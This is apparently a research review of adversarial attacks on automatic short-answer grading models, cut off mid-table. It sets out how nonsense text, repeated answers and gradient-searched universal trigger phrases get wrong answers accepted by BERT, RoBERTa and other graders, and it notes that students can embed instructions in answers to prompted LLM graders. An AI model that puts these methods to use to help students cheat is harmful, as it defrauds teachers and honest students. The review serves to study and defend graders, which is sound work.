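# Adversarial attacks on automatic short-answer grading models

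## Machine grading of short answers and what counts as an attack

Automatic short-answer grading uses a computer program to score free-text answers of a few words to a few sentences. Learning platforms such as Moodle and Edgenuity offer it, mostly as keyword matching, as Filighera, Ochs and colleagues noted in *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2022). Researchers have also built graders that learn from scored answers or from large bodies of text. Some of the mistakes these programs make follow patterns that a student could exploit. An adversarial attack is an attempt to use such a pattern to get credit for a wrong answer.

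In one example of the task, American pupils who had taken apart "mock rocks" in school science were asked, "How did you separate the salt from the water?" The reference answer, a model correct answer supplied with the question, was "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt." One pupil wrote "The water dried up and left the salt", which is correct although it doesn't use the word "evaporated". This is the opening example in *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013). The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has dozens of other answers to the same question. A grader has to distinguish between answers as short as "The water dried up" (labelled correct), "Evaporate" (only partially correct) and "By the Petri dish" (irrelevant).

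Essay scoring differs from short-answer grading because it also judges style and structure. One early essay scorer relied on features such as essay length, the number of prepositions and the variation in word length. Schneider, Richner and Riser (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, describe short answers as up to about a paragraph long and graded only on content. Bad spelling and grammar should therefore not cost a student credit. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, give the example "Pendas are eating bambboo", which should pass as an answer to what pandas eat. Their title quotes a string of random letters that one grader accepted as fully correct.

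### How the graders decide

The oldest of the four relevant designs still in wide use is the per-question classifier, which is trained on many human-scored answers to one question. *The Impact of Training Data on Automated Short Answer Scoring Performance* (Heilman and Madnani, 2015) describes a typical one. The program lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words in the training answers. It turns each answer into a row of ones and zeros that records which of these occur, and adds a marker for length. Regression then fits a function from these rows to the human scores, and the function is used to score new answers.

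Ding and colleagues' version uses up to 10,000 letter sequences of two to five characters and up to 10,000 word sequences of one to five words. The letter sequences are meant to handle misspellings, because a misspelled word still shares some sequences with the correct one. For example, "bambboo" and "bamboo" share "bam", "amb" and "boo". The version does not use a reference answer, and it takes word order into account only within the short sequences. Each new question needs its own large set of scored answers.

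A BERT-type grader does look at the reference answer. BERT is a language model that Google trained on books and Wikipedia, by having it fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence follows another. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020), in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, rebuilt a grader of this type that Sung and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. It works in three steps:

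1. The program joins the reference answer and the student's answer into one input, and BERT processes the two together.
2. A final layer produces three numbers, one each for correct, incorrect and contradictory.
3. The program converts the numbers into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest decides the label. With three labels, a probability a little over one third can be enough.

Because the reference answer is part of the input, one trained model can grade answers to any number of questions, including new ones. However, these models make many errors even without an attack. The rebuilt grader that Filighera and colleagues attacked had correctly labeled 74% of new answers to familiar questions and 67% of answers to new questions. In *Investigating Transformers for Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2020), Camus and Filighera tested a larger model of the same family, which was somewhat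 more accurate on familiar questions (79%) but not on new ones (66%).

The third design gives a new answer the score of the most similar answer that a person has already scored. In the version that Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2022) present in *Similarity-Based Content Scoring*, a relative of BERT turns each answer into a vector, or list of numbers. The program compares the new answer with every scored answer by measuring the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is near 1 when they point the same way. It then assigns the score of the nearest answer, or the score whose answers are most similar on average. The model trains on pairs of answers, with a target of 1 if both earned the same score and 0 if they did not. With the full training data, this grader performed about as well as a BERT classifier trained on each question. Schneider and colleagues instead set two thresholds on a similarity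 score and send answers that fall between them to the teacher.

BERT-based and similarity-based graders are both reference-matched, because each judges an answer by comparing it with a reference answer or with answers that people have already scored.

A prompted large language model needs no training on scored answers. The teacher or the software writes a prompt that contains the question, a reference answer or marking scheme, sometimes a few scored examples, and the student's answer. The model replies with a grade, often with a reason. Because the student's answer is in the same text as the grading instructions, a dishonest student can include instructions to the model in the answer, an attack that the older designs are not open to.

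### The datasets

Three public datasets carry most of the research on attacks.

| Dataset | Questions | Training answers | Test answers | Labels or scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank | 197 | 4,969 | 5,835 | five labels, often merged into three or two |
| Beetle | 56 | 3,941 | 1,258 | the same |
| ASAP-SAS | 10 | 17,043 | 5,224 | 0–2 or 0–3 points |

The SciEntsBank dataset contains school pupils' answers from 15 areas of science, and the Beetle dataset contains what students typed to a tutoring program about basic electricity. Dzikovska and colleagues prepared both for a 2013 research competition, with five labels: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, and non-domain, which covers replies such as "I don't know". The attack studies mostly use a three-label version, which keeps correct and contradictory and merges the other three into incorrect.

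That merger affects how to read their results. Of the 249 SciEntsBank test answers to familiar questions that carry the merged label "incorrect", 113 are partly right. Passing one of those is a smaller failure than passing nonsense.

SciEntsBank has three test sets, each further from the training data than the one before. The unseen-answers set has 540 new answers to questions in the training data. The unseen-questions set has 733 answers to new questions on subjects in the training data. The unseen-domains set has 4,562 answers from three science modules that the organisers left out of the training data. Beetle covers a single subject, so it has only unseen-answers and unseen-questions sets.

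ASAP-SAS comes from the 2012 Automated Student Assessment Prize competition and covers chemistry, biology, physics and English. Its answers are longer, averaging between 27 and 66 words depending on the question. It has marking schemes but no fixed reference answers, so Bexte and colleagues used scored answers from the training data instead. Each question has well over a thousand scored answers, which makes the dataset suitable for training a separate classifier per question, and Ding and colleagues attacked graders trained this way. Filighera and colleagues attacked reference-matched graders on SciEntsBank. Comparing the two lines of work therefore involves a change in both the dataset and the type of grader.

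### What makes an answer adversarial

An adversarial answer is designed to be accepted by the grading model even though a competent human grader would mark it wrong. This definition rules out most of the standard methods for attacking language models, which start from a text that the model labels correctly and reword it, with synonyms or paraphrases, until the label changes but the meaning doesn't. Ding and colleagues point out that applying this procedure to a correct answer yields another correct answer. Rejecting that answer is unfair to an honest student, but it is a different fault from accepting a wrong answer.

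An attack meant to gain credit must start from a wrong answer or no answer, and the result must still be wrong, though its meaning may change. Filighera and colleagues give the example of a question about why a germinating seed grows its root first. The reference answer is that the root takes up water. A pupil wrote that the root needs to help the plant stand up, and the grader rejected this. The grader accepted the answer once "immediately" was inserted before "needs", which changed the meaning slightly but left the answer just as wrong. The researchers removed "not" from their list of insertions because it can turn a contradictory answer into a correct one.

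Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, usually its gradients, which indicate how changing each input word would affect the output. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. In many attacks described as black-box, these include the probability the model assigns to each label, but a student normally sees only a grade. Filighera and colleagues designed their 2022 attack for an attacker who sees only the grade, assuming that students can submit practice work to the same grader during the term.

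Secrecy only partly protects a grader against white-box methods, since an attacker can search for an attack on their own model and then try it on the real grader. When an attack works on a model or dataset other than the one it was found on, this is called transfer. White-box attacks on prompted language models are less explored, and *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) still listed gradient-based attacks as future work.

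Attacks also differ in how many answers they work on. Most attacks involve searching for a change that works on one particular text. This is nearly useless in an exam, because the student would have to know the answer in advance or run the search at the desk. A universal attack is a method that works across many answers. The simplest kind is the universal trigger, a fixed short phrase that makes the model more likely to accept an answer when a student puts the phrase at the start. Finding a trigger may take expertise and computing time, but a student only has to memorize it to use it, and can share it with a whole class.

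### Measuring success

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Papers also call it the false positive rate or the misclassification rate. The base error rate is this same rate on ordinary wrong answers, before any attack. A flip is one answer whose label changes from incorrect to correct. Accuracy loss is the drop, in percentage points, in the share of answers that get the right label. The adversarial rejection rate, which Ding and colleagues use, is the share of adversarial answers that receive a score of zero.

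An invented example shows how much these can differ. A grader labels each of 100 answers correct, incorrect or contradictory, and all 100 should be labelled incorrect. It labels 85 incorrect, 3 contradictory and 12 correct. When a student adds the same phrase to the start of every answer, the grader labels 60 incorrect, 19 contradictory and 21 correct. Eleven answers that had failed now pass, and two that had passed now fail.

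| Measure | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 12% | 21% | 9 points up |
| Rejection rate (score of zero) | 88% | 79% | 9 points down |
| Flips from incorrect to correct | – | 11 | 9 net of the two lost |
| Accuracy | 85% | 60% | 25 points down |

One could correctly report the result of this attack as 21%, 11 answers, 9 points or 25 points. The accuracy loss makes the attack look most effective, but most of that loss comes from answers whose label changed from incorrect to contradictory, which doesn't benefit any student.

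Real results show the same gap. With one of the triggers that Filighera and colleagues found in 2020, accuracy on the 249 incorrect answers to familiar questions fell from 85% to 42%, but the number accepted as correct rose only from 31 (12.4%) to 53 (21.3%). They report the number of accepted answers alongside accuracy for this reason. However, they list all 53 as flips without subtracting the 31 acceptances the grader makes without a trigger, so the trigger's net effect was 22 more acceptances, or 8.8 percentage points.

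The total, 21.3%, is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust a grader in an exam where cheating is likely. Measuring the attack's effect requires subtracting the base error rate, because the grader accepts some incorrect answers even without an attack. The subtraction matters most when the grader is already poor. On unseen questions, the same grader accepted 27.4% of incorrect answers with no trigger, so a total of 30% there would mean the attack had almost no effect. In 2022, Filighera and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only wrong answers that the grader had rejected.

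Partial credit complicates the rejection rate, because an ASAP-SAS answer that earns one point out of three already counts as not rejected. If the hypothetical grader gave one point to 15 of the 79 answers it had refused, the rejection rate would drop from 79% to 64%, while the share accepted as fully correct would stay at 21%. Subtracting an ASAP-SAS rejection rate from 100% therefore doesn't give a figure comparable to a false acceptance rate from SciEntsBank.

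Quadratic weighted kappa answers a different question, namely how well the grader agrees with human graders on real answers. It is the usual measure on ASAP-SAS:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the human grader gave i points and the program gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The squared weight makes a two-point miss count four times as much as a one-point miss. Ding and colleagues' two automatic graders scored 0.67 and 0.77.

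Kappa is useful for checking whether a defence against cheating also reduces the grader's agreement with human graders on honest answers. It cannot measure an attack, because every human score on the 100 invented answers is zero. Observed and expected disagreement are then identical, and kappa is 0 however many of the answers the grader accepts. Kappa also does not give a base error rate. A kappa of 0.77 does not show how many ordinary worthless answers the grader accepts, and that figure is needed for comparison with a rejection rate for random letters.

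## Tests with random letters, random words and shuffled answers

The simplest test of a short-answer grader is to give it meaningless text. If random letters earn points, the grader isn't awarding those points for content. In 2020 Ding and colleagues generated 25,000 worthless answers to the ten ASAP-SAS questions, 1,000 with each of 25 methods. Later studies ran similar tests in other languages and on BERT-type graders, and got quite different results.

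### How the answers were built

| Method | How the program builds an answer | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | draws letters and spaces, all equally likely, up to the average answer length | 1 |
| Random words | draws words, all equally likely, from a general vocabulary | 1 |
| Letter sequences | joins sequences of one to five characters, common ones more often | 10 |
| Word sequences | joins sequences of one to five words, common ones more often | 10 |
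| Noun lists | draws nouns from the question material and from student answers | 1 |
| Shuffled answers | puts the words of a correct student answer in random order | 1 |
| Generated text | has the language model GPT-2 continue the opening words of a student answer | 1 |

The letter and word sequences have ten variants each because Ding and colleagues used five sequence lengths and two sources. The sources were the Brown Corpus, a million words of mixed American English, and the real student answers to the question. Question 3, for example, asks how pandas are similar to koalas and how both differ from pythons. For this question, single words from the Brown Corpus gave text that begins "arabian but the aid consultation backed", while five-word sequences from student answers gave "pandas and koalas are specialist in the article it generalists".

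Ding and colleagues included random letters as a baseline that any sound grader should reject, though they didn't expect students to type them. The noun lists resemble answers from a student who knows only a topic's vocabulary, and the GPT-2 text resembles answers from a student who pastes in sentences from a web search.

### Results on two graders

Both graders used a separate classifier for each question. One was a support vector machine, which represents each training answer as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that best separates answers with different scores. Its features were the letter sequences, word sequences and answer length described earlier. The other was a recurrent neural network, which reads an answer word by word in both directions, keeps a running summary at each word, and combines the summaries into a single score.

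An answer counts as "accepted" here if it scored above zero. On average, the support vector machine rejected about 77% of the worthless answers and the recurrent network only 53%. The support vector machine did better on every type of worthless answer but had a lower kappa on real answers, so choosing between the two by kappa alone would have meant choosing the recurrent network, which was easier to fool.

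Text built from student answers passed more often than text built from the Brown Corpus. Longer letter sequences passed more often than short ones, probably because they contain more whole words. Shuffled answers were the hardest type for the support vector machine, and Ding and colleagues report that "up to 60%" were accepted.

Results on some single questions were much worse than the averages. The support vector machine accepted more than 90% of the random-letter answers to question 2, which is about an experiment on stretching plastics. The recurrent network did the same on question 10, a physics question. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the two graders gave points to ordinary student answers that deserved zero, so their ordinary error rate can't be subtracted from these results. This matters little for random letters, since accepting 90% of them would be intolerable at any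 ordinary error rate, but it matters more for the shuffled answers and the text built from student answers, which resemble real ones.

### Why "nswvtnvakgxpm" passed

The support vector machine for question 2 gave this string full marks. To find out why, Ding and colleagues looked at which features occurred in the worthless answers with the highest scores. The top three were the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg", all of which the string contains. In real answers about the plastics experiment, "ns" occurs in "constant" and "nv" in "investigation", while "kg" is a unit of weight. Letter sequences let the grader give credit for misspelled words, but here it gave credit for the sequences even without a word around them. Removing them made the grader reject more nonsense but agree less with human graders on real answers.

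The three pairs can't fully explain the failure on question 2. With 26 letters and a space there are 729 possible pairs, so a random string of 13 characters has only about a 5% chance of containing at least one of the three. Even for a string of 300 characters, about as long as a wordy ASAP-SAS answer, the chance is only about 70%. Yet more than 90% of the random strings earned points. Other letter sequences may have helped, but the score that the model gives when it recognises almost nothing in an answer probably matters too. Later results with the same kind of grader also suggest this.

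The grader that accepted the string was not a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies BERT and large language models. Later papers often leave this unclear. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites "nswvtnvakgxpm" in a passage about the weaknesses that came with transformer models and similarity-based grading, and describes the grader only as an automated short-answer system. A reader could easily conclude that a BERT-type grader had given full marks to random letters, but Ding and colleagues didn't test a grader of that type.

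### The same kind of grader in four languages

In 2024, Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues extended these tests to German, French and Spanish in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*. They generated 468,000 adversarial answers, including some with inserted adjectives and adverbs, to questions 1, 2 and 10 of ASAP-SAS. Their only grader was a support vector machine with the same features as Ding and colleagues' version.

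They trained it separately on six sets of answers to each question, which gave 18 models. One set was the original answers by American pupils, roughly 1,700 to 2,200 per question, and another was a random sample of 300 of those. The other four sets, one each in English, German, French and Spanish, came from crowd workers and had 187 to 393 answers per question.

Most of these models rejected nearly all text built from letter sequences. One of them, trained on the full English data for question 2, rejected at least 99.9% of answers made of single random letters, whereas Ding and colleagues' support vector machine had accepted more than 90% of random-letter answers to the same question. The two set-ups differ in small ways. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues drew common letters more often than rare ones, kept punctuation, and ran the support vector machine in a different software library with its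 default settings. If changes this small can turn near-total acceptance into near-total rejection, the result behind Ding and colleagues' title is not typical of support vector machines.

Text built from the words of student answers was a more persistent problem. With the full English data, the rejection rate fell from 57% for single words to 43% for five-word sequences on question 1, and from 43% to 22% on question 2. On question 1, the Spanish model rejected less of this text (32% falling to 25%) and the German model rejected more (79% falling to 70%). On question 10, all six models rejected at least 77% of it, and the English and French models rejected nearly all of it.

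Students can copy from the question, although they can't sample from other people's answers. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues imitated this copying by joining random sequences of one to five words from the question text. On question 1, every model except the Spanish one rejected at least 95% of these answers. The Spanish model rejected between 55% and 61% and gave full marks to almost all the rest. On question 2, the rejection rate was between 76% and 80% with the full English data but about 25% in Spanish. On question 10, every model rejected fewer than half.

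Lists of nouns from the question were much less successful. Apart from two faulty models, the graders rejected about 99% or more of them. However, these lists were only six or seven words long, so the graders may have rejected them for being short.

### Models that accepted foreign-language text

The two faulty models were those trained on the sample of 300 English answers to questions 2 and 10. Both accepted every answer built from the words or letters of general English text. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues then gave them text in German, French and Spanish, which neither model had seen in training, and both still gave points to nearly all of it. The model trained on 300 answers to question 1 rejected nearly all of the same foreign text.

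Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suggest that the two models were trained on too few wrong answers to learn to recognize them. Only 43 of the 300 training answers to question 2 scored zero, and only 51 of the 300 to question 10. The table compares the share of zero-scored answers in each training set with the share of random general words that the resulting model rejected.

| Training answers | Question 2: scored zero | Question 2: rejected | Question 10: scored zero | Question 10: rejected |
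|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pupils, all | 13% | 99.8% | 18% | 17.8% |
| English pupils, 300 | 14% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| English crowd workers | 59% | 100% | 38% | 71.1% |
| German crowd workers | 32% | 93.5% | 40% | 87.8% |
| French crowd workers | 41% | 100% | 33% | 93.0% |
| Spanish crowd workers | 28% | 97.8% | 19% | 18.9% |

The figures for question 10 fit the suggestion well. Models trained on the three sets with fewer than 20% zero-scored answers accepted most or all of the random words, while the other three models rejected most of them. The full English set for question 2 is a clear exception. It has an even smaller share of zero-scored answers than the sample of 300, yet its model rejected almost everything. However, the full set contains 168 zero-scored answers and the sample only 43, so the number may matter as well as the share. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues found nothing striking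 when they compared question 10's score distribution and answer lengths with those of the other questions, and they leave its weakness unexplained.

The faulty model for question 10 accepted all the text built from general English but rejected nearly all the text built from student answers. It probably gave points by default when it recognised little in an answer, because most of its training answers had earned points. An English model can recognise almost nothing in a German sentence or a string of random letters. Such a default would also help explain why Ding and colleagues' grader failed on question 2, where only about 13% of the training answers scored zero.

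Kappa was a poor predictor of how many random answers a model would reject. On question 10, the model trained on 300 pupils' answers and the one trained on English crowd workers' answers both had a kappa of 0.56, but one rejected none of the random-word answers and the other rejected 71%. A model could also reject random answers well and grade real ones badly. The English crowd-worker model for question 2 rejected every answer made of random general words, but its kappa on real answers was only 0.15. More than half of its training answers had a score of zero, and a program that gave every answer zero would reject all the random ones.

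### Long nonsense and a transformer grader

In *A Transformer for SAG* (2022), Willms and Padó tested RoBERTa, a language model with the same design as BERT but a revised training procedure. They took a version already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then trained it separately on Beetle and SciEntsBank to compare student answers with reference answers and label them correct or incorrect. This makes it a reference-matched grader, unlike any that Ding and colleagues or Laarmann-Quante and colleagues tested.

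Willms and Padó made nonsense answers by drawing random words from the answers in two test sets, Beetle's unseen questions and SciEntsBank's unseen domains. They generated 200 strings in each of three length bands, based on the lengths of real answers. Short strings ranged from the minimum to the median, average strings covered the middle half of the range, and long strings ranged from the median to the maximum. One short string is "path in is or is closed has incorrect", and one long string has 93 words.

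RoBERTa rejected 97.5% of the short strings on Beetle and 95.5% on SciEntsBank, but only 43% and 33% of the long ones. The table shows these results as false acceptance rates, beside the rate for the real wrong answers in the same test sets.

| Answers | Beetle, unseen questions | SciEntsBank, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Real wrong answers | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Short random strings | 2.5% | 4.5% |
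| Average random strings | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Long random strings | 57.0% | 67.0% |

Random-word strings of ordinary length passed no more often than real wrong answers, and on SciEntsBank they passed less often. Long strings passed more than twice as often as real wrong answers on SciEntsBank and more than five times as often on Beetle.

Length might affect the grade because correct answers in the training data tend to be longer than incorrect ones. The median lengths are 54 and 41 characters in Beetle, and 60 and 51 in SciEntsBank. These differences are small, but they were large enough for the model to learn.

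A second experiment confirmed the effect without using nonsense. Willms and Padó repeated each student answer once or twice, which adds length and no content. These are the false acceptance rates for the wrong answers:

| Test set | As written | Repeated once | Repeated twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle, unseen answers | 9.5% | 26.2% | 37.6% |
| Beetle, unseen questions | 10.5% | 30.9% | 41.1% |
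| SciEntsBank, unseen answers | 12.4% | 27.4% | 39.4% |
| SciEntsBank, unseen questions | 25.3% | 38.4% | 48.3% |
| SciEntsBank, unseen domains | 25.5% | 41.1% | 51.3% |

Because the same answers appear in every column, subtracting the first column from the others gives the effect of the attack. One repetition added between 13 and 20 percentage points, and two added between 23 and 31. The wrong answers include some partially correct ones, which the two-label scheme counts as incorrect. After two repetitions, RoBERTa also accepted correct answers more often on all five test sets. This is the easiest manipulation in the three studies for a student to carry out, since it requires only copying and pasting. It is also easy for a teacher to spot, and Willms and Padó recommend that a person review all unusually long answers.

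### Is a shuffled answer wrong?

Random letters are clearly wrong answers, but shuffled answers are harder to classify. Ding and colleagues say that "Pandas like to eat bamboo" should pass and "bamboo Pandas eat like to" should not, but they also say that "bamboo" alone is an acceptable answer to what pandas eat. Human graders usually mark short answers for content and ignore grammar, so they could reasonably give credit for the shuffled version too.

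Willms and Padó made the opposite choice and kept the original labels when they shuffled the answers in their test sets, so a correct answer still counted as correct when its words were out of order. They also removed some kinds of words. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that RoBERTa still accepted after each change. Content words here are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

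| Test set | As written | Shuffled | Content words only | Content words, shuffled | Nouns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle, unseen answers | 88.6% | 58.5% | 56.8% | 38.0% | 58.0% |
| Beetle, unseen questions | 62.5% | 39.2% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| SciEntsBank, unseen answers | 75.1% | 70.4% | 64.4% | 62.5% | 52.4% |
| SciEntsBank, unseen questions | 86.6% | 86.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% | 50.2% |
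| SciEntsBank, unseen domains | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 46.0% |

On SciEntsBank, shuffling made almost no difference, and RoBERTa accepted between 70% and 87% of the shuffled correct answers. This is mostly accurate grading under Willms and Padó's labels, which count those answers as correct, but it would be a worse failure than Ding and colleagues' own figure of up to 60% if shuffled answers were labelled incorrect, as theirs were.

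Shuffling the words destroys the content of answers to some questions but not others. The model trained on Beetle was much more sensitive to word order. Willms and Padó suggest this is because many Beetle questions are about electrical circuits, where it matters what is connected to what, and word order often carries that information. One of their shuffled answers, "bulb there damaged is a", is still easy to understand, but a shuffled sentence about which terminal connects to which bulb may not be.

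Willms and Padó thought that human graders would probably accept some of the shuffled answers, but they didn't test this. Ding and colleagues didn't have people grade theirs either. The ASAP-SAS answers are longer, and 50 jumbled words are far harder to read than five, so Ding and colleagues were probably right to label many of their shuffled answers as wrong. But an answer needed only one point to count as accepted, and a patient human grader might find one point's worth of content in some of them. The figure of up to 60% is best read as an upper limit on the automatic graders' error.

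The same doubt applies to text built from sequences of student words. The fragment "pandas and koalas are specialist" contains a point that pupils made in real answers to question 3. For question 2, one of Laarmann-Quante and colleagues' generated answers includes "3 trials" and "they were the same length". A real answer with full marks proposed starting the plastics at the same length and running more than two trials. Some answers like these probably contribute to the low rejection rates for five-word sequences. The labels are much more reliable for random letters and words from general text.

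Shuffling is also not much use for cheating, because the student must already have a correct answer to shuffle. The test measures whether a grader can distinguish a student who understands how the ideas fit together from one who only knows the right words.

Removing words did not help wrong answers pass either. RoBERTa accepted between 2 and 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers when their nouns were removed. It still accepted about half of the correct SciEntsBank answers without their nouns, although what remains can be as uninformative as "there is a damaged". Willms and Padó suggest that RoBERTa may be able to reconstruct the missing words because it was originally trained to fill in hidden words. They also replaced each deleted word with a dash to check whether the shorter length had caused the drop in acceptance, but this made little difference.

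### Nonsense tests since 2025

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 ran similar tests on newer graders, though none reports an acceptance rate for purely random letters. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues ran the test closest to the earlier ones, on a similarity-based grader for medical exams. They built 14,657 answers from words in the questions' patient descriptions, and the grader accepted 6.1% of them. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues found far higher acceptance rates for question text on most of their models for questions 2 and 10. The medical grader gives credit only when an answer's similarity to a scored answer passes a threshold, and the expected answer is usually just the name of a disease.

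*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* replaced SciEntsBank answers with fixed non-answers, such as the word "solution", and had Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight large language model, grade them. The model rejected more than 90% of them. In some of the failures, it treated "solution" as a full answer and filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer in its prompt.

A scorer built on GPT-5 models did not show the length effect. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) used it to score 545 written responses, averaging 54 words, to questions about handling situations at work or in a team. Repeating a response lowered the average score slightly, from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5. They contrast this with an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi, in which the same change raised a transformer-based system's scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. Unlike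 RoBERTa's task, the GPT-5 scorer's task had no reference answer to match, so the newer model may not be the only reason the results differ.

Walsh and Ivan also replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random. When they edited 30% of the characters, the text was barely legible, but the average score hardly changed (2.98). At 50% it fell to 1.70, close to the minimum. This scorer apparently tolerated heavy misspelling but still gave low scores to nearly random text. Ding and colleagues' support vector machine didn't do both on question 2.

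Smaller language models did worse in a 2025 competition. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, Šindelář and Bojar (2025) had three models rate answers from 0 to 100 against a source text, then either shuffled the words of the answer or replaced the source text with an unrelated one. They expected ratings close to zero after these changes. The average rating fell from 66 to 13 for GPT-4.1-nano and from 83 to 33 for Gemma-3-27b, but only from 62 to 55 for Mistral-7b. However, they report the two manipulations together, and a shuffled answer may still deserve some credit, unlike an answer to an unrelated text.

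## Trigger phrases found by searching inside the model

The random-text tests used the same kinds of nonsense on every grader, but an attacker with a copy of a grader can search for a universal trigger suited to that model. Wallace, Feng and colleagues published the search method in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) and tried it on other tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Filighera and colleagues adapted it to a BERT grader a year later.

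### How the search works

Trying every phrase isn't practical. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 900 million two-token phrases, and the attacker would have to test each one on many answers. The attacker instead uses the model's gradients to narrow the choice, which makes this a white-box attack because it requires access to the model's internals.

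The attacker first decides which label the model should give, which for a cheating student is "correct". The search then looks for the phrase that solves

arg min over t_adv of E[ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t is an answer, t_adv is the phrase, f(t_adv; t) is the model's output for the answer with the phrase in front, and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. The loss L is low when the model gives ỹ a high probability, and E is the average over all the attacker's sample answers. A phrase that works on only one answer barely lowers this average, so the search favours phrases that work on many.

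The search has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a phrase length and puts a filler such as "the the the" before every answer in a batch.
2. The program runs the batch through the model and computes the gradient of the loss at each position in the phrase, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position, it scores every token in the vocabulary with the formula below and keeps the best few dozen as candidates.
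4. It tries these candidates in the model itself, working from the first position to the last. After each position it keeps only the few partial phrases with the lowest loss. This procedure is called beam search.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on new batches until the phrase stops improving.

The formula in step 3 is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line around the current token:

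arg min over e′ in V of (e′ − eᵢ)ᵀ ∇L

Here eᵢ is the vector for the token now at position i, V is the set of all token vectors, e′ is a possible replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ. The product estimates how much the loss would change if e′ replaced eᵢ.

As an invented example with two-number vectors, suppose "the" has the vector (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). Replacing "the" with "none", at (−0.4, 0.6), changes the vector by (−0.6, 0.5), so the estimated change in loss is −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8. Replacing it with "plant", at (0.3, 0.2), gives an estimate of only −0.05. The search therefore keeps "none" as a candidate and probably drops "plant".

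Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once, but the estimate is reliable only for small changes. Swapping one word for another is a large change, so step 4 is to test the candidates on the model. On classification tasks, Wallace and colleagues found that keeping several partial phrases in the beam search hardly helped, while trying more candidates for each position helped a lot.

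For film reviews, they excluded opinion words from the search and still found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also attacked models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence made one model misclassify 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions.

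This second task is closer to grading against a reference answer, with "follows from" roughly equivalent to "correct". A cheating student would need a trigger that pushes the model toward "follows from", and the search mostly failed to find such triggers. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predicted "follows from" when the two sentences shared many words, and a fixed phrase can't add the right words for every pair. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found the same imbalance in a RoBERTa model that checks claims against evidence. One-word triggers aimed at "refuted" cut the model's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) on supported claims from 0.94 to 0.06, but triggers aimed at "supported" cut its score on refuted claims only from 0.85 to 0.75.

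### Aiming at "correct"

As Filighera and colleagues describe the original method, step 3 selects candidates that favour the label the attacker wants, but the beam search then keeps the phrases that most increase the loss on the true label. These goals are equivalent when there are only two labels, but their grader has three, so a phrase can shift a wrong answer from "incorrect" to "contradictory", which still gets no credit.

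They therefore tried a beam search that maximises this quantity instead:

TargetedLogSoftmax(ỹ, x) = Σᵢ log( exp(f_ỹ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(xᵢ)) )

Here xᵢ is the i-th answer in the batch, fⱼ(xᵢ) is the number that the model's final layer gives to label j, and j runs over the three labels. The fraction is the probability of the wanted label. Another invented example shows how the two objectives can disagree about a wrong answer:

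| Phrase | P(incorrect) | P(correct) | P(contradictory) | Loss on true label | Log P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.61 | −1.39 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.92 | −0.69 |

The original beam search selects phrase A because its loss is higher, but the model then labels the answer contradictory. The targeted version selects phrase B, which gets the student the mark. Apart from the sign, the formula is the same cross-entropy loss for the wanted label that Wallace and colleagues give as their goal. The change is its use in the beam search.

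### The attack on a BERT grader

Filighera and colleagues trained ten copies of the BERT grader on SciEntsBank with the same settings and attacked the one that performed best overall. They ran the search on 1,227 Beetle training answers labelled "incorrect" and tested the phrases on SciEntsBank. This imitates an attacker who doesn't have the grader's training data, though the search still needs the grader's gradients. They left out contradictory answers because the grader labelled only 18 of Beetle's 1,049 correctly even without an attack.

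The search tried a few thousand phrases on Beetle. The researchers then tested the 20 most successful on SciEntsBank, with these results for the best phrase on each test set:

| Test set | Wrong answers | Accepted without a phrase | Accepted with the best phrase | Added | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
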